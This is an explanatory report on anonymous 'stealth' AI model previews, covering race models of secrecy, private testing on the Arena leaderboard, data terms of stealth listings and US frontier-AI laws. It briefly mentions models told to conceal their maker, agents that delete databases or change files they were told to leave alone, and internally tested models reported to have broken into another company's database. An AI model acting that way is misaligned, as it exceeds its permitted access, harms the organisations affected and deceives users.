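Another argument for secrecy is that developers may cut corners on safety to stay ahead if they can see how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically, with teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

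Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake unless s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader sets s at Δ/e, or at full safety if Δ is larger than e. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions.

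If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. A weak team can win only if all the others are even weaker, which makes a dangerous winner less likely when capabilities vary widely. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Conditions | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
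|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first row fits the paper's main conclusion that more information brings more danger. In the second row, the teams are less hostile and capability matters less relative to risk-taking. Knowing nothing is still safest, but it is safer for the teams to know both teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. Real developers know at least something about their own capabilities, so the last two columns matter more for a disclosure rule.

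*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model. In its race between two states, the one with the higher score doesn't always win. A state with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is very large, even a tiny lead guarantees victory, as Armstrong and colleagues had assumed.

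When the simulations included luck, public information was more dangerous than private information only if the race was highly decisive. In one simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information became more dangerous when decisiveness (m) reached 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, a close rival gains less by cutting corners, and weak competitors can also learn from public information that they are too far behind to race.

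Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed they were far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. In contrast, the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik publicly showed a real but narrow lead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. These examples show how the model could apply but don't test it.

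An anonymous AI model can create the kind of false impression that drove the missile race. When users attributed Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek, a rival that believed them would have overestimated DeepSeek's progress until Xiaomi was named as the developer.

Whether AI developers resemble the dangerous case depends partly on how decisive a small lead is and how hostile the rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a new technology builds on an existing one, as most new AI models do, and this favours secrecy. They also expect less corner-cutting when the loser is only slightly worse off, and losing a week's attention to another company's coding model is usually a small loss. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of technology races, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

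Both race models also assume that the teams have no control over what information is shared and that the race has a single prize, whereas AI developers choose what to reveal and compete again with every release. A stealth test already lets rivals measure the model, so the race argument gives little reason to hide the developer's name. It gives a stronger reason not to make a developer publish the abilities of a powerful model that is still inside the company. It doesn't apply to a confidential report to a regulator unless the report leaks.

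### Which gains have the strongest claim?

A gain has a strong claim to protection if it depends on secrecy and benefits people other than the developer. The ranking below treats the two forms of copying separately.

1. Keeping the design from rivals has the strongest claim. It helps developers recover the cost of research, which encourages more of it, and they can keep this secret while giving their names.
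2. Blind judgement comes next, because users also get fairer comparisons. The name needs to stay hidden only until people have rated the model.
3. Room to fail quietly has a moderate claim, since it can encourage testing before launch. The claim covers disappointing performance but not harm to users.
4. Surprise has a weak claim. It mainly benefits the developer, which gives most of it away by letting the public use the model.
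5. Preventing distillation is a reasonable aim, but anonymity does little to achieve it. Limits on access work better.
6. Publicity does depend on anonymity, but users get almost nothing in return for not knowing who made the model.
7. Testing on real work gives no reason for secrecy at all, however useful it is, because a developer can do it under its own name.

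## What does private testing do to public leaderboards?

Blind votes help the public compare models only if the published ranking reflects those votes fairly. Private testing can distort the ranking, because a developer can test several unreleased models under code names, see their scores and release only the one that did best. Most of the evidence concerns Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

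### How votes become scores

An Arena voter can prefer one of the two answers, call a tie or mark both as bad. The site chooses which models to pair, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, so a model's percentage of wins depends partly on its opponents.

Arena corrects for this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. The method gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that model i beats model j with this probability:

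P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

Arena's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. It then converts each strength into a score, which is 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β. With scores R in place of strengths, the formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri) / 400))

Suppose one model scores 1300 and another 1250. The difference of 50 points, divided by 400, is 0.125, and 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75. The stronger model should therefore win 1 / (1 + 0.75) of the votes, or about 57%.

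Scores near the top are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points under the formula, or an average of roughly three points per place.

Chance can easily move a score by that much. For a model facing opponents of equal strength, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 347 / √n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes (Arena's minimum) and 6.3 points after 3,000.

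### Who was testing in private?

The main study of private testing is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It combines records of about two million battles, Arena's term for paired comparisons, and examines 243 public models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones.

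Arena's published data left out private tests, so the researchers collected their own sample. From January to March 2025, their script entered about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all. It asked each model who it was and who had trained it, then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from conversations where a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking. After each vote, the site showed the models' code names, so the researchers could match them to the answers. A model called "kronus", for example, answered 73 times that it was Llama, trained by Meta.

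The researchers attributed 64 private models to ten providers in this way and could not identify 14 others. But the method can fail. Several of Arena's own experimental routers answered that OpenAI or Google had trained them, and one Amazon model named Amazon in only three of 37 answers. The method would probably miss more models today, since at least one coding tool now instructs stealth models not to reveal their maker.

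Meta had by far the most private models. The researchers found 27 on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that handle images. On the main leaderboard they found ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. They could not see the private scores, so they could tell that Meta had the opportunity to choose a model that scored well by luck, but not whether it did.

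### What is the best of 27 scores worth?

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. On average, that score exceeds their true score by the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Variants tested (N) | Expected maximum of N draws | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
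|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22.0 points | 12.7 points |

A developer that tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 13 points by luck, enough to climb roughly four places near the top. Singh and colleagues get larger figures because they approximate the expected maximum as √(2 ln N), which gives 2.57 instead of 2.00 for 27 variants.

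A later estimate supports the smaller figures. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) repeatedly resampled 4,676 Arena battles to see how much the best of 27 scores would gain from chance. With a median of 163 battles per model, the gain was 45 points. He projected that it would fall to about 10 points at 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the live leaderboard. If a single AI judge with a single prompt replaced the human voters, the gain with that many battles would still be 41 points, because adding more doesn't cancel out one judge's consistent errors.

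If Arena collects another 3,000 votes on the winning variant and averages them with the first 3,000, the excess falls by about half, to 6 points. If it counts only votes cast after the release, the excess disappears. Hays and colleagues also point out that private testing gives no advantage from noise if the public score uses only fresh data.

This changes when the variants differ in real quality. Singh and colleagues consider variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With a standard error of 6.3 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21, and the best of 27 would score about 42 points above the average variant. Chance accounts for only 9% of the variance, so about 4 of the 42 points are luck. The other 38 reflect a real preference among Arena's voters, and new votes would not remove them.

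Singh and colleagues treat the whole 42 points as bias, which goes too far if the leaderboard is meant to show which released model voters like best. Their complaint about fairness is stronger, because a rival with equally good variants but no private votes to help it choose might well release an average one and rank far lower. In one of their simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants and pick the best.

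The Leaderboard Illusion also describes an experiment on the real site. In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in both pairs, so even the second result doesn't prove a difference in quality. Each test had only two submissions, so the experiment illustrates the problem but can't measure its size.

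### Votes as training data

A developer that tests on Arena also gets prompts from real users. If it serves the model through its own API, it receives every prompt sent to that model. Developers whose models run on another company's service could request at most 20% of the data from their models' battles from Arena. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

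Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. By comparison, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Part of the gap came from how often Arena showed each model. On one day in January 2025, a Google model code-named "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the researchers sampled. The highest daily figure for the start-up Reka was 5 of 151. Each company's highest day overstates its usual rate, but the difference between the two companies is too large to be due to chance.

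The researchers tested whether the data helps by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training mix came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to judge each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
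|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. Old prompts are more useful because Arena's users repeat themselves, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025. Data from private tests could therefore help a developer do better on Arena without making its model better at much else. The experiment doesn't show that any developer trained its models this way.

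### Models that stopped appearing

Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues report that 205 of the 243 public models had been "silently deprecated". They counted a model as retired if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025.

The figure of 205 appears to include models that Arena had retired openly, since 205 plus the number of openly retired models is more than 243. The study's percentages for each type of licence imply that about 167 models had stopped appearing without being on the official list. Of these, 64% were open-weight or open-source.

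Retiring models can distort the scores of those that remain, because users' questions change over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model that is good at Russian would not benefit if Arena had already stopped showing it. In a simulation with four models and 2,000 battles, the researchers changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final order of the other three as well. Private variants add to the pressure to retire models, because Arena shows new models more often and daily votes are limited.

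### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model took second place on Arena. Meta had entered an experimental version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one it released for download, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles for people to inspect, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies.

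Selection by luck can't explain this case, because the model Meta tested was not the one people could download. That would have been true even if Meta had tested only one variant, and collecting a million votes would only have made the score more precise.

### How well did Arena answer the study?

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Both LMArena and Cohere's researchers had interests to protect, but much of the disagreement can be settled with arithmetic and the published policies.

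The simplest dispute was about how much of the leaderboard's data came from open models. LMArena put the share at 40.9%, not the 8.8% the study had implied. The study's current text gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together, so the two sides now nearly agree.

LMArena was also right to criticise the study's original claim that private testing could add 100 points. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve. The researchers had chosen the curve's width, and that width determined the result. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 from the formula above. The current version of the study simulates actual battles and reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although one of its summary boxes still gives 100 points from ten.

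But LMArena's 11-point figure applies only to identical variants. The Decoder reported the researchers' reply that versions of a model often differ in ability, in which case the gain can be much larger. LMArena considers such a gain legitimate because it comes from a better model. That is a reasonable defence of the score, but it doesn't address the complaint that some developers had more chances to find their best model.

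LMArena also argued that fresh votes quickly remove the bias. This is true in the long run, but LMArena explained in the same reply that it had been listing pre-tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A model's first public score could therefore be based entirely on votes from private testing, when the model was likely to get the most attention.

LMArena replied that the identical Aya models' scores were within the expected margin of error. LMArena was right, and the researchers should not have treated a 17-point gap as surprising. But a developer exploits this same margin of error by publishing the better of two scores.

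The claim that the policy was unstated was partly wrong. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, more than a year before the study. But those rules described testing "an unreleased model" and did not say that a developer could test many at once. LMArena promised to say so explicitly in future, which suggests that the criticism was partly justified.

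LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could submit as many variants as its system could handle. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But according to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never used private testing before their experiment. Cohere's nine tests show that LMArena accepted requests for private testing, but they do not show that every developer had known it could make them.

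On training data, LMArena correctly objected that a 112% gain on Arena-Hard doesn't mean a 112% gain on Arena itself, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge. Singh and colleagues note that Arena-Hard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's (98.6%), but a model trained to do well on one could still gain less on the other.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That explains some of the unequal data shares but does not reduce the advantage they bring. LMArena also did not really answer the criticism about withdrawn scores. It said that it had always published results only for publicly available models, so the public never learns how many variants a winning model beat.

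### What changed, and what is still private

Arena has since changed several of its rules. The middle column below combines the 2024 rules with LMArena's account of its practice in early 2025. The right-hand column comes from the newest version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Subject | Before the study | Present policy |
|---|---|---|
| Several variants at once | Not mentioned in the written rules | Open to all developers, with no fixed limit |
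| Score of a privately tested model | Listed after 2,000 votes, including private ones | Marked "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive |
| Data for the developer | Up to 20% of the votes | Conversation data, with no stated share |
| Retired models | 47 listed in the site's code | All recorded in a public list |

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the mark until 2,000 fresh votes came in. The current rule covers every model tested anonymously before release, but it does not specify how many fresh votes are needed to remove the mark.

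Arena responded to the Maverick problem by requiring written confirmation from developers that want a score before release. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Developers must also keep a ranked model available for at least 30 days. The policy doesn't set out how Arena would detect a difference, though the fingerprinting methods described earlier could help.

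The scoring method changed too. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the site began giving less weight in July 2025 to battles between models that appear often. This makes the scores less dependent on how often Arena shows each model, but it doesn't change who receives the prompts. The update also widened the margins of error. Arena now also requires every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only.

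Arena did not adopt the study's two most far-reaching proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer can test. Nobody appears to have repeated the count of private variants since 2025, so it is unclear whether any developer still tests as many as Meta did.

Even if only fresh votes counted, a developer could still gain an advantage by releasing several nearly identical models and letting each collect its own public votes. In a simple example from Hays and colleagues, ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. In simulations using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026, a single extra copy lifted some models by seven places or more.

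Their solution is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. No model can then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy A first. If A scores 1310 and B happens to score 1322, B's score drops to 1310, so the developer gains nothing from the second copy. Arena wouldn't need to know which models were copies, but it would need reasonably honest rankings, and a developer could have a reason to misreport. For instance, a developer that mainly wanted to win the leaderboard for open-weight models might rank its open model above a better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model couldn't lower the open model's score.

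## What risks does an undisclosed preview pose to users and the public?

Visitors to an arena usually submit a question or two. Marketplace users have much more to lose if they misjudge who will receive their data, because a single request can contain a company's entire codebase. Ox Alpha, available on a marketplace, accepted about a million tokens at once.

OpenRouter's general terms first mentioned a separate agreement for stealth models in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to terms of service. The current version of the agreement dates from 14 September.

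### What users agree to

Under the agreement's payment clause, OpenRouter gives users free access to a stealth model in return for their content. In its enterprise terms, OpenRouter defines content as both prompts and answers, so the provider can receive the code the model writes as well as the code the user sends.

The provider may train on this content only if the model's listing discloses the training, in which case the provider receives full logs and keeps them. Users grant OpenRouter a perpetual, irrevocable licence, which OpenRouter can extend to the provider only for training, evaluating and improving that model. A provider that doesn't train on the prompts may still keep them, and the agreement sets no time limit or deletion procedure.

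OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a hashed identifier, a code calculated from account details that is hard to reverse. The provider can normally still tell which prompts came from the same account. Hashing also doesn't remove names or email addresses from the prompts themselves, such as customers' email addresses in a log file. The agreement includes a promise that providers won't be able to identify individual users and a warning that they will receive any personal data in a prompt. In practice, the promise depends on OpenRouter's contracts with providers, which forbid them to try to re-identify anyone. Users aren't party to those contracts and may not know who the provider is.

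Users also guarantee that they have every right and consent needed to share what they submit. Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a stealth model to find a bug and pastes in a file containing customers' addresses. The programmer has guaranteed that those customers agreed to let the provider have their data. But the shop could hardly have asked them, because it couldn't tell them who the provider was. A general consent to share data with suppliers might be enough in some places, though the shop couldn't check whether the provider met any conditions of that consent.

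The agreement reduces this problem by banning health and financial information, data about children under 13 and other sensitive categories, but it also makes the user responsible for any mistake. If the file included bank details, the programmer broke the rules, even though OpenRouter and the provider know far more about where the data went.

### Can people consent to an unnamed recipient?

Someone who tries a stealth model on a textbook exercise or public code can consent well enough without knowing who made the model, because the recipient learns nothing it couldn't find elsewhere. Consent to share private material requires knowing more. Le Recul's *Une IA anonyme a récolté le code de milliers de développeurs*, published five days after Z.ai claimed Ox Alpha, argues that users should ask who has their data, where, for how long and under which law. Users couldn't answer any of those questions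 while Ox Alpha was anonymous.

A preview's terms protect users only if the company keeps them, and users can't judge an unknown company's record or take it to court. Constantin argued during the test that the terms were more useful to know than the developer's identity, which is true for a user who knows neither.

The developer's name did matter for some US companies. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The department said the companies it was adding advanced China's military modernisation through AI research, SiliconANGLE reported. Zhipu replied that the decision "lacked factual basis", according to TechCentral. A company with a policy against sending code to firms on that list couldn't apply it to Ox Alpha while its developer was undisclosed.

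Users can rely on OpenRouter to some extent, since it knows who the provider is and has a contract with it. But OpenRouter doesn't promise in the agreement that it has checked the provider's security, and it told Ox Alpha's users that it was not the model's "developer, owner, or provider". Its privacy policy, which ConductAtlas quotes, advises people who don't want a company to train on their prompts to choose a provider that commits not to. With a stealth model, they have to trust that commitment without knowing which company made it.

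Named companies also collect data through free or discounted models. OpenCode's *Zen*, the guide to its model service, lists several examples. Nvidia logs the use of its free models and warns people not to submit personal or confidential data. Meta offers a large discount on one version of Muse Spark 1.3 to users who let it train future models on their prompts and answers. A ban on stealth tests would therefore not stop people from trading data for access, but they would know which company they were dealing with.

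### Conflicting promises about Ox Alpha

Data terms differ between stealth models, and even between two hosts of the same model.

| Stealth model and host | Does the provider keep prompts? | May it use them to train or improve the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ox Alpha, OpenRouter | Yes | No |
| Ox Alpha, OpenCode | No | No, since it keeps nothing |
| Space Bunny, OpenCode | No | No |
| Big Pickle, OpenCode | Yes | Yes |
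| Crouton Alpha, OpenRouter | Possibly | No |

OpenRouter's documents on Ox Alpha also conflicted. The listing ruled out training and referred users to the stealth agreement for all other uses. But according to Le Recul, the 6 July agreement, then in force, allowed OpenRouter to collect, share and license users' content for training. The listing's specific promise would probably override the agreement's general terms, but users had to find both documents and work that out themselves. The September version of the agreement largely fixes this by making training depend on the listing.

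OpenCode promised zero retention and OpenRouter said the provider kept everything, but these statements could both have been true. OpenRouter explains that a provider's policy can differ between endpoints, the separate connections through which it offers a model. Z.ai might have kept the prompts that came through OpenRouter and deleted those from OpenCode, and users had no way to check.

People also misunderstood the terms. A popular French video told viewers that Ox Alpha came with a written promise of zero data retention. Le Recul thinks people had read "not used for training" as "not kept". The video's maker may also have confused OpenRouter's terms with OpenCode's. The difference between training and retention matters because a company that never trains on stored prompts can still lose them in a security breach or have to hand them over under a court order.

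It is also unclear where the data went. OpenCode now tells users that it hosts all its models in the United States, but that statement may not have covered Ox Alpha in August. Z.ai's *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* revealed that Ox Alpha had run entirely on Chinese AI chips, but these can operate in any country.

Keeping prompts can make a model safer. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because some attacks are spread over many requests that may each look harmless. OpenAI agrees in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, but it is developing a way to detect them while still offering zero retention. When an anonymous provider keeps prompts, users lose privacy without knowing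 whether anyone is using the logs to look for attacks.

### Missing safety information

Without a public system card, outsiders can't tell whether the developer tested a stealth model for dangerous abilities or which requests the model blocks. The developer may have tested it thoroughly without publishing the results.

The risk from an undisclosed preview depends on what people can already do with other models. If a stealth model is worse at writing malicious software than free models with known makers, it gives an attacker nothing new. It can still write insecure code or delete the wrong files, as named models can, but users can limit the damage by keeping it away from important systems. A stealth model near or beyond the level of the best public models could give attackers a new ability, and defenders wouldn't know they needed to prepare.

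Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai offered to the public while it was holding back the weights of a related model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai had announced the two-week delay on 14 August, six days before the anonymous listing, because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the delay for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

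This doesn't show that Z.ai was careless. A developer that runs a model itself can block dangerous requests or switch the model off, but it can't control how people modify or use the model once they have downloaded the weights. Z.ai may also have tested Flash separately or found it less capable. But it released Flash's weights when it claimed the model, two days before it released those of GLM-5.3. Until Z.ai claimed the model, people using Ox Alpha couldn't have known whether the concerns about GLM-5.3 applied to it.

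Independent testers could fill some of this gap, but OpenRouter's agreement makes their work harder. Safety researchers often check a model's safeguards by trying to get around them. The agreement forbids this and makes no exception for research.

Users must also not "publicly disseminate confidential technical information regarding the performance" of stealth models, but the agreement doesn't define "confidential". The word may cover only what a provider tells someone in private, in which case the clause affects few people, because providers tell most users almost nothing. But it could also cover users' own measurements, and the clause would then forbid benchmark results like those people published for Ox Alpha. Given this uncertainty, a cautious tester who discovered a dangerous ability might stay silent. OpenRouter could remove the doubt by stating that users may publish their own measurements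 and safety findings.

### Who answers when something goes wrong?

Suppose a coding agent that runs on a stealth model deletes a company's database. The company can complain to OpenRouter, which has a general support page and can contact the provider. But the stealth agreement doesn't name a contact for reports of harm or oblige the provider to reply. An outsider whose records were in the database is in a worse position, because they may not know that a stealth model was involved.

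Being able to remove a listing at once helps in an emergency. But to stop Ox Alpha completely, someone would have had to contact both OpenCode and OpenRouter, or persuade Z.ai to switch the model off. Withdrawal also makes a failure harder to investigate, because the user can no longer repeat the request that caused it.

Before a business accepts a supplier, it would normally ask where the supplier stores data, how it protects that data, who can see it and who pays if something goes wrong. It can't ask an anonymous provider these questions. OpenRouter lets customers avoid providers that keep prompts or train on them, and OpenCode lets a team's administrator disable individual models. A business can use these controls to keep its staff away from stealth models, but they don't give it enough information to approve one.

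Under the agreement, users may not use a stealth model on behalf of a third party unless the terms expressly permit it, so a software agency shouldn't assume that it can use one on a client's project. Ox Alpha isn't available through OpenRouter's regional service, so a European company that needs its data processed within the EU couldn't have used the model that way.

### Has a stealth test harmed anyone?

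No marketplace or arena test appears to have led to a confirmed data theft, a successful attack or serious damage to anyone's systems. The closest thing to documented harm is in Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026). The cybersecurity company found that people had registered 80 web domains containing Ox Alpha's name in the six days before Z.ai claimed the model.

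Some of these domains offered a chat page for Ox Alpha, which had no official one. The pages passed users' questions to the real model and returned its answers, so their owners could read both. One invited visitors to paste in an entire codebase. Another was Google's top result for the model on the day of the reveal. After Z.ai claimed Ox Alpha as its own and the free listing closed, the pages stopped working, which suggests that they were not connected to the company.

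Netcraft shows that the owners of the imitation websites could have stolen data, but it doesn't report that anyone did. Well-known models attract imitators too, but users can compare an imitation with the developer's real website, and the developer can ask a web host to remove it. Z.ai couldn't have requested a removal without revealing itself as the developer. Netcraft advises businesses to treat a stealth model like any software component of unknown origin, which they may test in a controlled setting but shouldn't trust with their codebases.

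The lack of confirmed harm is mildly reassuring. Ox Alpha and Space Bunny together handled more than 260 trillion tokens while they were anonymous, so someone would probably have noticed if ordinary use often caused serious harm. Leaks are harder to notice, because stolen code might not turn up for years and its owner might never connect it with a model that now has a different name. Misuse by attackers would be harder still to trace to a particular model. Unreleased models can also harm outsiders. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal test had broken into another company's database, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

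### Can anonymous previews make models safer?

People choose to use a stealth model on a marketplace, and the listing tells them that its maker is anonymous. The test is short, and they can stop at any time. These are substantial protections for someone who reads the terms, but they don't exist in a silent trial, which users can't refuse. Even on a marketplace, they do little for a customer whose address someone else puts in a prompt, and a user who stops can't take back the data already sent.

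Early public use can also expose faults before a wide launch, because thousands of programmers will try things that the developer's own testers didn't think of. Serafim Batzoglou, for example, got empty answers from Ox Alpha, a problem that a developer would want to find before customers paid for the model. A trial could also reveal safety faults, such as an agent that changes files it was told to leave alone. Stored prompts would then help the developer find the cause.

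Stealth testing could plausibly make models safer, but no developer appears to have described finding and fixing a safety fault this way. A named preview would also give users somewhere to report faults. Anonymity therefore improves safety only if the developer would otherwise have skipped the public trial or made it much smaller.

Public trials are also a poor way to find the most dangerous faults. If a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network, its developer might learn this from a public trial only after someone has done it. A developer that suspects its model could do this should test it with vetted partners before any anonymous preview. A week of anonymous use is a reasonable way to look for bugs in an ordinary coding model, as long as people keep private material out of their prompts.

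## Do the laws of California, New York and Illinois reach a stealth test?

People who try a stealth model usually have no system card. California requires developers to publish one, or a shorter transparency report, when they deploy a new frontier model. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The duty to publish applies to a stealth test only if the model is large enough and the test counts as deployment. All three laws exempt access that is mainly for evaluating a model, and no court or agency appears to have decided whether this exemption covers a public preview under a code name.

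### What California requires at deployment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

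A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. The report would give users of a stealth model someone to complain to, but it wouldn't tell them who keeps their prompts.

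A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing something specific, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

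Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that even frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a report. But only large ones risk the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general enforces the penalty, and private parties can't sue over a missing report, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

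Host platforms do not have to report on other companies' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts such models is not a frontier developer in New York, and California defines the term the same way.

### What does "deploy" mean?

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment.

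The basic definition doesn't mention a launch, a price or the developer's name, so it covers a free, anonymous preview as well as a paid product. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly included a company's internal use. The review came before SB 53 and was about internal use, but it supports the view that a developer can deploy a model before launching it. SB 53 is narrower than some of those texts, because a model that only the developer's staff can use isn't available to a third party.

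SB 53 doesn't define "third party", which in a marketplace test could mean the host or its users. Arguing that it gave the model only to OpenRouter wouldn't help a developer much, because OpenRouter takes a stealth model to offer it to customers, not to evaluate it. The distinction between host and user matters more in an arena, because the site's business is evaluation but a visitor may only want an answer to a question.

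It is also unclear whose purpose counts. It could be the developer's, because the developer makes the model available. A company that opened a model to the public mainly to learn how well it worked would then be exempt, whatever people did with it. But it could also be the third party's, since the "use, modification, copying" in the basic definition are all things the third party does. The exception would then cover a laboratory that tests the model for the developer, but not a programmer who uses it for ordinary work.

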